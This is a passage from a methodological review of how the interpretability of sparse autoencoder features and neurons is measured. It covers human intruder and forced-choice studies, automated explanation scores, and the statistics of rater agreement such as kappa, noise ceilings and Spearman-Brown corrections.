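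Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features cannot be both monosemantic and on-or-off. We can't tell from this how many resemble the coffee and coffin case, because weak activations that are just vaguer versions of the same concept could produce the same result.

They did not test neurons or a randomised control. Any judge could easily spot the intruder for a control feature that fires only on "file", since four of the five passages would have "file" highlighted. The intruder test, like the explanation-based scores, would therefore probably be poor at separating trained networks from random ones.

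### Neurons against dictionary features in image models

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared neurons with learned directions using a forced-choice test in which a measure of image similarity replaced human participants. The simulated answer was whichever new image was more similar to the images that strongly activate the unit. They checked these answers against the human answers that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected. The two matched moderately in a network's early layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and less well in later layers.

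They found that directions obtained by clustering activations were easier for the simulated participant than neurons were, and that untrained networks showed a similar gap. Bricken and colleagues had similarly found readable features in a network with shuffled weights. In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) have since proposed an automated odd-one-out test for neurons and SAE features, which also uses similarity models instead of people.

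Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested the comparison with 481 people recruited online, who gave 16,835 responses across three experiments. The features came from non-negative matrix factorisation rather than an SAE. Like an SAE, this method rebuilds a layer's activations from a set of learned directions (a dictionary), but neither the directions nor their strengths can be negative. The researchers considered it more stable than an SAE and better suited to networks whose activations are never negative.

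For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and learned ten dictionary features from the layer's activations on those images. They kept the feature that was most often the strongest of the ten. Each participant saw either only neurons or only features, and completed 40 forced-choice trials after a practice session.

In the first experiment, participants could choose the right image without recognizing what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to fish scales, the images that activate it most strongly show fish, and those that activate it most weakly may show dogs. A participant can then choose the fish without noticing the scales. In the second and third experiments, the researchers chose weakly activating images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones.

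| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, without the category control | ResNet50 | 78.8% ± 1.5 | 83.5% ± 1.4 |
| II, with the control | ResNet50 | 76.2% ± 1.6 | 85.1% ± 1.4 |
| III, with the control | VGG16 | 77.1% ± 1.6 | 81.5% ± 1.5 |

Features did better than neurons in every comparison, and the gap in ResNet50 nearly doubled when the shortcut was harder to use. The advantage was also larger in deeper layers. But the difference is far smaller than the 12-point gap in the 2023 blind rating. After the correction for guessing, participants in Experiment II recognised the pattern in about 52% of neuron trials and 70% of feature trials.

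The smaller gap could have several causes besides the switch from text to images. Participants saw only strong activations, where even a polysemantic neuron may respond mainly to one of its concepts. They also only had to recognise a similarity between pictures, which is easier than forming a hypothesis that covers all of a unit's behaviour. An image neuron can therefore do quite well on this test even if Jermyn would have scored it zero.

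Colin and colleagues also matched each feature to a neuron instead of sampling features at random from a dictionary. This makes the pairing fair, and they checked that the chosen features affected the network's decisions at least as much as the neurons did. They leave to future work how well people would do with a typical feature from a dictionary for the whole layer.

ResNet50 and VGG16 looked about equally interpretable when judged by neurons, but ResNet50 was ahead by 3.6 points when judged by features. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 relies more on superposition, because its dictionary features are spread over more neurons, and that judging it by single neurons therefore underestimates its interpretability. The evidence for the ranking is modest, since the reported p-value of 0.016 appears to be one-sided and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. With only two networks, it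 is also hard to know whether superposition explains the difference.

### When guessing beats chance

Guessing between two images should be correct 50% of the time. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds in practice. The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They could rule out whichever new image resembled the weakly activating ones.

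Baselines affect comparisons between networks. In the earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored about 83% and ViT-B/32 about 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the order reverses. But the guessing formula above, which also accounts for the smaller room for improvement over a higher baseline, gives about 57% for both networks. It seems safer to say that the original difference disappears.

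The same shortcut could have affected the comparison of neurons with dictionary features, since the two kinds of unit may have different baselines. The category control should have made elimination harder, though the researchers thought it only partly successful. A group of participants who saw uninformative images for both kinds of unit would have shown whether the baselines differed. The intruder test for text may need a similar check. If a feature tends to fire on nouns, for example, a judge might spot the intruder because its randomly highlighted words include "of" and "the", without knowing what the feature represents.

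### A comparison without a right answer

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes a large user study that resembles these tests but measures preference. The paper also introduces the MonoSemanticity score, which automatically measures how similar a unit's activating images are to one another. The score computes similarity with a separate image network and gives more weight to pairs of images that both activate the unit strongly.

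To validate the score, the researchers showed people two grids of images and asked which looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Each grid held the 16 images that most activate one unit. The units included neurons from CLIP, a model that links images with text, and features from three SAEs. In total, 71 crowd workers judged 1,000 pairs of grids. Each pair received three answers, and the majority answer was used.

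The majority agreed with the score on 79.0% of pairs. Agreement was about 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to at least 93% when they differed by more than 0.8. (The paper reports 93.5% for the widest gap in its text and 100% in its appendix.) The score is useful for separating very clear units from very unclear ones, but of little use for comparing two units of similar quality.

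Including neurons probably made the task easier. The neurons in CLIP's last layer all scored about 0.01, while the features' scores varied widely, so many of the pairs with a large gap may have compared a good feature with a neuron. The researchers plan to publish only the majority choice for each pair as a benchmark. Without the three separate answers, the benchmark's users can't calculate how often the workers agreed, or tell whether 56% reflects a weak score or pairs that people can't distinguish either.

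### Recognising a pattern and explaining it

Intruder tests and forced choices measure whether people can recognise what a unit's examples have in common, but not whether they can describe it correctly. Ronge and colleagues found the "coff" feature wrongly labelled "references to coffee". A judge who believed that label could still easily pick out a passage about a council budget from among four about coffee.

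Paulo and Belrose leave out explanations because they reject the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a few words. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell what activates it. This is reasonable, since people can recognise a face or a style of music they could not describe. But someone using features to audit a model has to report what the features represent, and an intuition is hard to pass on or check.

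*Capability ≠ Interpretability* comes closer to testing an explanation in its experiments on vision transformers. Participants studied an SAE feature from one of six models. Some then clicked on the part of a new image where they thought the feature was active, and others described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The researchers compared the clicks with maps of where the feature fires, so a click has something close to a right answer. They used one network to measure how well the descriptions fit the activating images, and another to measure how similar different people's descriptions were.

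On the clicking task, where random guessing would score 50, the average feature score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, to 86 for a conventional model of similar size. The two tasks gave broadly similar rankings of the six models. The study didn't test neurons, so it can't show whether features are easier to understand than neurons.

Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features (3.68 out of 5), although this model came last on both the clicking task and agreement between descriptions. A study that collected only opinions might have ranked DINOv2 first, which is a good argument for using tests over ratings.

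A more direct test of an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines explanation utility as

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

where "correct" means that a person rightly predicts the model's behaviour on new examples. If people are right 60% of the time without an explanation and 85% of the time with one, its utility is 0.25. A misleading explanation can have a negative utility.

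## How closely automated scores track people on individual features

An automated score used to select or discard individual features needs to match human ratings of those features, not just the overall gap in ratings between features and neurons. A correlation across a sample containing both can't show this, because the gap alone can produce a high value.

### Correlation from the gap between groups

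Suppose a sample is half features and half neurons, and each unit has a human rating and an automated score. On both measures, the average feature is $d$ within-group standard deviations higher than the average neuron. In the worst case, the rating and the score are unrelated within each group.

The features' average lies $d/2$ above the overall average on both measures, and the neurons' average lies $d/2$ below it. The gap between the groups therefore adds $d^2/4$ to the covariance of the two measures and the same amount to the variance of each, which was 1 within the groups. The correlation across the whole sample is

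$$r = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}$$

| Gap between groups, $d$ | Correlation across the whole sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.80 |

With a gap of three standard deviations between the groups, a score that is uncorrelated with human ratings within each group still has an overall correlation of 0.69 with them. The gap also inflates any real agreement within the groups. When the correlation within each group is $w$, the numerator becomes $w + d^2/4$, so a weak within-group correlation of 0.3 gives an overall correlation of 0.78 at the same gap.

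The gap between features and neurons in the 2023 rating was so wide that a correlation pooled across both would have revealed little about how well scores match people on individual features. The studies below all leave neurons out of their human comparisons, which avoids this problem, though some have related ones.

### How well an explanation fits

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well a written explanation related to a passage on which the feature fired. The four options ranged from an explanation unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. This scale resembled the one Claude 3 Opus had used to score specificity for Anthropic. People rated 700 passages covering 81 features, and each feature's human score was its average over at least five passages. The description of the exercise doesn't mention blinding or give the number of raters.

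The researchers then compared these averages with five automated scores, including surprisal and embedding scoring. Surprisal scoring measures whether an explanation helps a language model predict the text of activating passages more than that of other passages. Embedding scoring turns the explanation and the passages into vectors and checks whether the activating passages lie closer to the explanation than the other passages do.

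| Automated score | Spearman correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

The split between the top three scores and the bottom two is fairly convincing, but the order within the top three isn't, because with 81 features the 95% intervals for fuzzing (about 0.55 to 0.79) and detection (about 0.42 to 0.72) overlap.

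Two scores can track people about equally well and still disagree with each other. On a larger set of 800 explanations, simulation and detection had a Spearman correlation of only 0.44. This means that their errors are largely different, so averaging them should help. If the same correlations held in one sample, the average of the two scores' ranks would correlate with the human scores at

$$\frac{0.60 + 0.59}{\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 0.44}} \approx 0.70$$

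which is about as good as fuzzing alone. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible, and this calculation supports them. It also means that evidence for one automated score doesn't carry over to another.

Automated scores for the same explanation can differ widely. One feature was explained as links containing query parameters, the part of a web address that requests specific data. This explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge mostly had to distinguish highlighted links from other highlighted text, while the simulator had to work out which parts of each link activated the feature.

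Another feature, vaguely explained as words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. In one passage the feature fired on "to close down", but the simulator predicted activity on "waited" and a different "to". The explanation was good enough to identify the kind of passage but not the words within it. A person could reasonably rate either explanation high or low, depending on whether they thought an explanation should identify the passage or the words.

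The results above concern how well an explanation fits a feature, not how easily people understand the feature itself. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, which uses no explanations, came closer to testing how easily people understand a feature. The correlation between the best model and a person was also higher in that test, at 0.84.

### Matching proportions

Some studies have people and an automated scorer rate the same features but report only the totals. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced an SAE that draws on several layers of a model at once. They gave people and GPT-4o the same scoring instructions and the activating passages for 100 of the SAE's features. Both sorted the features into low-level (such as a word in one of its senses), high-level (such as a sentence pattern) and undiscernible, and gave each an interpretability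 score from 1 to 5.

The proportions in the three categories were almost identical, and most of the interpretability scores differed by less than 2 points. Shi and colleagues describe this as a high degree of alignment. They report neither a correlation nor kappa for the comparison, and do not mention blinding.

Two raters can use each label equally often and still agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose that people and GPT-4o each label 100 features, calling 50 low-level, 40 high-level and 10 undiscernible. If they assign these labels independently, they will agree on about 42 features, and both will call only about one feature undiscernible. Kappa would be zero even though a bar chart would show identical proportions.

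The small differences in scores are not much better evidence, because nearly all of this SAE's features scored well. GPT-4o gave them an average above 4.4. Suppose that people and GPT-4o each gave 60% of the features a 5, 30% a 4 and 10% a 3, for an average of 4.5. Even if both assigned scores at random in those proportions, they would be within a point of each other on 88% of the features.

Actual agreement was probably higher than this, since both judges saw the same passages. We can't tell how much higher from the published figures, but a table of the two judges' labels for each feature would have shown it.

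### 97% agreement and a correlation of 0.74

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *C2R* to show how very high agreement can coexist with a moderate correlation. They developed a training method that discourages an SAE from spreading one concept over several features. They scored the SAE's features with GPT-5-mini and recruited three people to check the scores.

The three annotators repeated the whole automated procedure on 30 features. For each feature, an annotator read the activating examples, wrote an explanation of at most 30 words, and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. Each annotator made 450 predictions in total. A feature's score is the proportion of correct predictions. Jin and colleagues do not say that the annotators were blind to the type of SAE, but blinding matters less here, as in the intruder test, because each prediction is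 either right or wrong.

| Compared with GPT-5-mini | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching predictions | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| Correlation of feature scores | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The annotators and GPT-5-mini made nearly the same predictions. The match rates average 97.3%, while the correlations average 0.74, and chance agreement explains only a small part of this difference. In the one complete set of test passages that the paper prints, five of the 15 match the explanation. If that were typical, chance would produce about 56% agreement, and a match rate of 97.3% would still give a kappa of 0.94.

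The correlation is lower because it depends on the few predictions on which they differed. The match rates correspond to 10, 15 and 11 differences out of 450. Each one moves a feature's score by a fifteenth, or 6.7 points, which is a lot if most features have similar scores. When two sets of scores have the same average and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{D}{2\sigma^2}$$

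where $D$ is the average squared difference between the paired scores. Suppose that there are 12 differences, all on separate features, half of them in the person's favour. Then $D$ is 12/30 × 6.7², or about 17.8. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, the correlation is 0.74. If the features are more varied and the standard deviation is 10 points, the same 12 differences give a correlation of 0.91.

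So the match rate overstates how well the automated score ranks features, because most of the predictions were probably easy and did nothing to distinguish one feature from another. The correlation of 0.74 partly reflects how alike the features were and how coarse a score based on 15 predictions is, so it is not evidence that GPT-5-mini misunderstands features. Testing each feature on 100 passages would probably raise the correlation. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 30 features; its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9.

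These numbers are encouraging for the automated score in another way. GPT-5-mini's average accuracy for the two kinds of SAE in the human study was about 92%, so if the 30 features were typical, it made about 35 wrong predictions. An annotator who differed from it on at most 15 predictions would have made at least 20 or so of the same mistakes. This suggests that many of the errors came from features that behaved unexpectedly and would have misled any judge.

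Jin and colleagues also rescored their features with GPT-5, a larger model. The five SAE designs ranked in the same order under both models, although for one design the two models' scores for individual features correlated at only 0.81. Comparisons between designs can therefore be more stable than scores for individual features.

### When most candidates fail

High raw agreement is easiest to achieve when almost every feature deserves the same verdict. By contrast, most candidates should fail in a search like the one in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, where Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features that control personality traits such as extraversion in a model's writing. They began with features that fired much more often on descriptions of one end of a trait than the other, then amplified or suppressed each one while the model answered open-ended questions. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking,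 judged whether the answers changed as expected, and people provided a second check.

The verdict in this study is about a feature's effect on behaviour, not whether a person can understand the feature, and the two can differ. Zhang and colleagues note that a feature closely tied to certain inputs does not always have a significant effect on the output.

An invented example shows how to assess a model in this role. A model and a panel of experts independently judge 1,000 candidates:

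| | Experts keep | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Model rejects | 50 | 550 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model finds 150 of the 200 features that the experts want, so its recall is 75%. But only 150 of the 400 features it keeps are ones the experts would keep, so its precision is 37.5%. The two agree on 700 of the 1,000 verdicts. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 56%, which gives a kappa of

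$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} \approx 0.32$$

An agreement rate of 70% with the experts is lower than the 80% a model would get by rejecting every candidate without looking. That model would have a kappa and a recall of zero.

A kappa of 0.32 may be good enough for a first filter, since the model spares the experts from looking at 600 candidates, though it also rejects a quarter of the good ones. It would be a poor replacement for the experts because most of what it accepts is wrong.

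If the model filtered first and the experts saw only the 400 candidates it kept, they would find the 150 good ones but miss the other 50. The final list would be just as trustworthy, but nobody could calculate recall or kappa from it. Having people check a model's selections improves those selections, but to measure how well the model judges, people also need to rate a sample of the candidates it rejected, preferably without knowing which ones those are.

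### Blind raters and a second human opinion

Two recent studies used blind raters and reported how well the raters agreed with each other. Without knowing that agreement, it is hard to tell whether a correlation of, say, 0.8 between automated scores and human ratings leaves room for improvement.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent that explains an SAE feature in three parts: what activates it, which tokens it promotes when someone amplifies it, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu. A language model rates the proposed connection from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a pass.

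Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the same explanations for 40 features. They saw neither the automated scores nor each other's ratings.

| | Spearman correlation | Same pass or fail verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Automated score and researcher 1 | 0.81 | 38 of 40 |
| Automated score and researcher 2 | 0.78 | 37 of 40 |
| Researcher 1 and researcher 2 | 0.87 | 37 of 40 |

Kappa between the two researchers' verdicts was 0.83, so they agreed more often than the high pass rate alone would explain. On these figures, the automated score predicts one researcher's verdict almost as well as the other researcher's verdict does.

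The way Liu and colleagues chose the 40 features probably raised these correlations. They deliberately included features with low, middle and high automated scores. This is a sensible way to make sure that raters see some bad explanations, but it gives the sample a wider spread than the features as a whole, which had an average score of 4.0 out of 5. Correlation rises with spread, for the same reason that it rises when a sample includes neurons. If the correlation among all features is $r$, and the sample's standard deviation is $u$ times as large, the correlation in the sample is roughly

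$$r_s = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

In a separate check, GPT-5.6 Sol rescored the explanations from the full set of 250 features, and its ratings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.65 with the original ones. It would be surprising if two language models agreed less than a model and a person did, so the human figures may be higher because scores varied more among the 40 features. If their spread were 1.5 times that of the full set, a correlation of 0.65 would become 0.79, close to the human figures. Liu and colleagues do not report the spread, so this is only a possible explanation. Still, it would be unwise to expect a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings for features chosen at random.

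The ratings also covered only whether a connection was plausible, which is narrower than whether a feature is understandable. When the researchers classified the connections into three types (the same concept at both ends, a related concept, or no supported connection), they agreed on only 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.58. Experienced researchers can evidently agree that an explanation is good and still disagree about what kind of relationship it describes.

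In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) ran a blind comparison on a different kind of component. Some language models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They used SAE features to explain which tokens go to each expert in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Two people and a language model then judged whether each of 150 passages matched an explanation, with six passages for each of 25 experts.

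| | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 0.81 ± 0.07 | 0.49 ± 0.17 |
| Person and model | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.15 |

The ranges are standard deviations from repeated resampling, so the two rows do not differ significantly. The model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but agreement between people was modest. Based on these figures, chance alone would produce agreement on more than 60% of the passages, so an agreement rate of 81% is less impressive than it looks.

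The task may have been harder than judging a typical SAE feature. Lasy and colleagues found that an expert in the model usually handles several unrelated kinds of text. For example, one responds to preprocessor directives in C code and also to spices and herbs. A rater therefore has to compare each passage with a long description of many patterns and decide whether a partial match with any of them counts. A feature with a single clear pattern and a one-line explanation should produce less disagreement.

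The study also compares people's labels with the model's by passage rather than by expert. Each expert has only six passages, so one label changes its agreement rate by 17 points. The results support using the model to label passages, but they can't show whether people and the model would rank the 25 explanations in the same order.

### Passages that give the answer away

People and models can also agree for a reason unrelated to the explanation. Jin and colleagues print the test passages for a feature explained as words for round or circular shapes. Five of the 15 passages mention a circular or round object, such as a crater or a watch bezel. The other ten concern unrelated subjects, including Facebook and American football. Someone who had never seen the explanation could pick out the five because they are the only ones with an obvious common theme. The explanation helps mainly with a passage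 about "the eleventh round" of a racing series, where "round" doesn't refer to a shape.

This probably contributed to the 97.3% match rate. The annotators and GPT-5-mini each wrote their own explanations, which must have differed in wording and sometimes in substance. But if the activating passages stand out anyway, different explanations will lead to the same predictions.

This problem is common with random text. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage is unlikely to contain the word that activates the feature. A test with random passages therefore can't show whether the context matters, which is why the 2023 study added examples of a unit's top tokens in other contexts. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate similar features as the non-activating examples. For the feature above, these might include passages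 about square objects or rounds of golf.

Highlighting can also leak information. In fuzzing, the incorrect examples have random tokens marked. One that Paulo and colleagues print, for an explanation about positions in American football, marks "about" and "men". A judge might reject these just because they look arbitrary. Lasy and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose in the intruder test, gave activating and non-activating passages similar numbers of highlighted tokens, but a judge can still see which kinds of word are marked.

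The proportion of activating passages affects how impressive a score looks, too. Lasy and colleagues report F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A judge who says "yes" to every passage has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to $p$, the share of passages that activate the unit, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

A judge that always says yes gets an F1 of 0.67 when half of the passages are activating, but only 0.26 when 15% are, as in Lasy and colleagues' test. Their average of 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b is nearly twice this baseline, while an F1 of 0.7 on a balanced test would be hardly better than always saying yes.

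The most direct way to detect shortcuts is to give the judge a wrong explanation, such as one from another feature. If the score barely falls, the judge can get the answer from the passages alone. Paulo and colleagues include random explanations as a baseline for their fuzzing and detection scores. The human comparisons above do not describe a similar control, but one would be easy to add by swapping a tenth of the explanations between features without telling the raters. The swapped explanations would have to be analyzed separately, because a group of obviously bad explanations would inflate the correlation between human and model scores, just as a group of neurons would.

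### Choosing features with an imperfect score

The correlations between people and the better automated scores mostly lie between 0.6 and 0.85. If human ratings and automated scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation $r$ can be converted into the probability that they put two randomly chosen features in the same order:

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Correlation | Probability of the same order |
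|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

With a correlation of 0.7, the automated score and the human rating rank about one in four pairs of features in opposite order. Most of those pairs will be features of similar quality, so their order hardly matters. Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistency in the human ratings, which no automated score could predict.

A correlation of this size is more useful for choosing a group of features. The automated score would be good at removing unclear features, though poor at finding the clearest ones. Under the same assumptions, if someone kept the tenth of features with the highest automated scores, people would rate about 95% of them above the median feature but place just under half in their own top tenth.

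These figures apply only to features and tasks like those in the original comparison. A correlation for how well explanations fit is not a reliable guide to whether people can understand a feature. A score that works on a sample with many bad explanations may also be much less informative after a researcher removes them. If a claim about a model depends on one feature, such as one that is supposed to detect deception, a high automated score is a reason to examine that feature first, but someone still has to read its examples, including the weak ones.

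## What disagreement between raters implies for validating automated scores

Two people who rate the same features will rarely agree perfectly, and where they disagree, no automated score can match both. More than a century ago, psychologists working on tests of mental ability found how to calculate the effect of such inconsistency on correlations.

### The noise ceiling

Suppose that a person's rating of a feature, $X$, is the feature's true value, $T$, plus a random error. The true value here just means the average rating that a very large number of similar people would give. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from the true values:

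$$R_X = \frac{\mathrm{var}(T)}{\mathrm{var}(X)}$$

An automated score, $Y$, likewise consists of a stable value, $S$, plus an error of its own, for example from the passages that happened to be in the test. Unrelated errors don't make $X$ and $Y$ rise and fall together, so the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ equals that of $T$ and $S$. But the errors do widen the spread of both measures, which lowers the correlation:

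$$r_{XY} = r_{TS} \times \sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

A perfect automated score has no error of its own ($R_Y = 1$) and correlates perfectly with the true values ($r_{TS} = 1$). Its expected correlation with one person's ratings is therefore $\sqrt{R_X}$, the noise ceiling.

The formula also shows how to estimate reliability. Two similar raters share the same true values but make separate errors, so their expected correlation is $\sqrt{R_X R_X} = R_X$. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.64, a perfect score would correlate at 0.80 with each person's ratings.

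An automated score can agree with raters more than they agree with each other, because disagreement between two raters reflects both people's errors, and a perfect score would add none of its own. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people evaluate language models, follows a different and common rule of thumb, that an automated judge can't be expected to agree with raters more than they agree among themselves.

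Published ceilings also measure different things. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and language models represent abstract concepts, uses the correlation between two independent panels of raters. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meaning, uses the square root of the panel's reliability. If a panel's reliability is 0.64, the first method gives a ceiling of 0.64 and the second gives 0.80. A second panel would achieve the lower figure, but a noiseless score could exceed it. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both types of ceiling and notes that a measured correlation can exceed either one because of sampling noise.

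Averaging several raters raises the ceiling because their random errors partly cancel. If one rater has reliability $R$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

| Agreement between two raters | Ceiling, 1 rater | 2 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
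| 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An automated score can match human ratings poorly even after correcting for disagreement between raters. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in images. They disagreed so much that the highest correlation an automated estimate could reach was 0.366 with a single rating per image. This ceiling would rise to 0.780 with ten ratings per image and 0.870 with twenty. With the ratings the study collected, the ceiling was 0.737 and the automated estimate reached 0.262. Dividing 0.262 by 0.737 gives a corrected correlation of 0.355, so most of the shortfall came from the estimate rather than from rater disagreement.

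### The two-person intruder check

The scores from Paulo and Belrose's two human judges correlate at 0.87. If we take that as the reliability of one person's scores, a perfect automated scorer would correlate at about 0.93 with one person and 0.96 with the average of the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlations with the two people average 0.78. Dividing by 0.93 to correct for human inconsistency gives about 0.83, so under this assumption the inconsistency explains only a small part of the gap between Claude and a perfect scorer.

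With only 40 features, all of these figures are imprecise:

| | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One person and the other | 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.93 |
| Claude and one person | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Claude and the other person | 0.69 | 0.48 to 0.82 |

The ceiling for one person could be anywhere from about 0.88 to 0.96.

The difference between Claude's correlations with the two people may not be due to chance, even though the intervals overlap. The two people's scores were so similar that Claude should have matched both about equally well. Under a standard test for correlations that share a variable, a difference this large would arise by chance well under 1% of the time. However, the test assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and scores from three to five items each do not.

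More random error in one person's answers doesn't explain the difference very well. To lower Claude's correlation from 0.86 to 0.69, that person's reliability would have to be 0.64 or less, and the two people would then be expected to correlate at no more than 0.80. They correlated at 0.87, which is within sampling error of that limit but still suggests that they had something in common that Claude lacked, most likely the items themselves.

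A score based on few items contains a lot of luck. For a feature on which a person's long-run accuracy is $p$, the standard error after $n$ items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 65% accuracy, the standard error of a feature's score is about 0.12 with 15 items and 0.24 with four. The share of very high and very low scores in the main sample implies that true accuracy varies between features with a standard deviation of roughly 0.25. If so, the scores of two people who each answered a different four items per feature would correlate at only about 0.60, even if the two had identical ability and judgement.

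Paulo and Belrose don't say whether both people answered the same items, but a correlation of 0.87 would be surprising if they hadn't. With shared items, an unusually easy or hard set of passages shifts both people's scores for a feature in the same direction. Their agreement then shows that people respond similarly to the same items, but it overstates how well a handful of items measures the feature.

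Claude's corrected correlation could be 0.83 or close to 1, depending on who saw which items. If four items measure a feature with a reliability of 0.60, a score based on other items can correlate with the ratings at no more than $\sqrt{0.60}$, or about 0.78, which Claude's average correlation would already have reached. Giving each person a separate random set of items would show which value is right without requiring more ratings.

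### Noise, leniency and different concepts

The formula treats all disagreement as random error, but some disagreement persists when the same people rate the same feature again. One rater may be more lenient than another, and they may also differ on what counts as one concept. For example, someone who accepts a spelling pattern as a concept would call the feature that fires on both "coffee" and "coffin" monosemantic, while someone who thinks a concept must be a meaning would call it polysemantic.

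| Source of disagreement | If the same person rates again | Averaging many raters | Subtracting each rater's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Changes | Removes it | Has no effect |
| Leniency | Stays the same | Removes it if every feature gets the same raters | Removes it |
| Different idea of a concept | Stays the same | Blends the two ideas | Has no effect |

Differences in leniency are the easiest to deal with. They affect correlations only when different people rate different features. In that case, either pairing, as in Google DeepMind's study of Gated SAEs, or rescaling removes them, as long as each rater sees a similar mix of features.

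Disagreement about what counts as a concept is harder to handle because averaging can hide it. Suppose half of a large panel rates the "coff" feature 5 out of 5 and the other half rates it 1. A second large panel would reproduce the average of 3. But another feature could get the same average because everyone found it moderately clear. An automated score of 3 would match the panel's average for both features, even though no rater gave the first one a 3. Researchers have to either specify in the rubric whether a spelling pattern counts as a concept or report the two groups' ratings separately.

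High agreement between raters doesn't rule out this problem either. Two colleagues who have worked together on SAEs may share a definition of "concept" that other people would reject. The two-person intruder check partly avoids this because each item has a right answer, which is not true of most rating studies.

Very low agreement can also be hard to interpret. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators rated the output of an interpretability system on seven qualities, such as comprehensibility and faithfulness. The average reliability of a single rater was 0.066, although two raters' scores were within one point of each other in 78% of comparisons. The researchers attribute the low reliability to people with different levels of expertise using the scale differently, rather than to random disagreement.

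The raters may disagree mainly because some are more lenient than others, but agreement within one point is weak evidence for this when ratings cluster on a few neighbouring values. The reliability measure counts differences in leniency as error, so it would be more informative to subtract each rater's average and calculate agreement again. Agreement would rise sharply if leniency were the main problem.

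### Correcting a crowd's mistakes

Crowd workers are cheaper than researchers and less likely to share their assumptions, but they make more mistakes. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured these mistakes for explanations of neurons in image models. Workers saw an explanation, such as the name of an animal, and selected the images that matched it. An explanation's score was the correlation between the concept's presence in an image and the neuron's activation, over all the images and not just those that activated the neuron most strongly.

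In a test with known labels, the workers were wrong about 23% of the time. When a concept is rare, this error rate can make even a perfect explanation correlate weakly with their answers. Suppose that a concept appears in 1% of images and a neuron fires on exactly those images. Among 10,000 images, one worker would correctly select about 77 of the 100 that contain the concept, and wrongly select about 2,280 others. The perfect explanation would have a correlation of only 0.13 with that worker's answers. Averaging the answers of nine workers would raise this to 0.36, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

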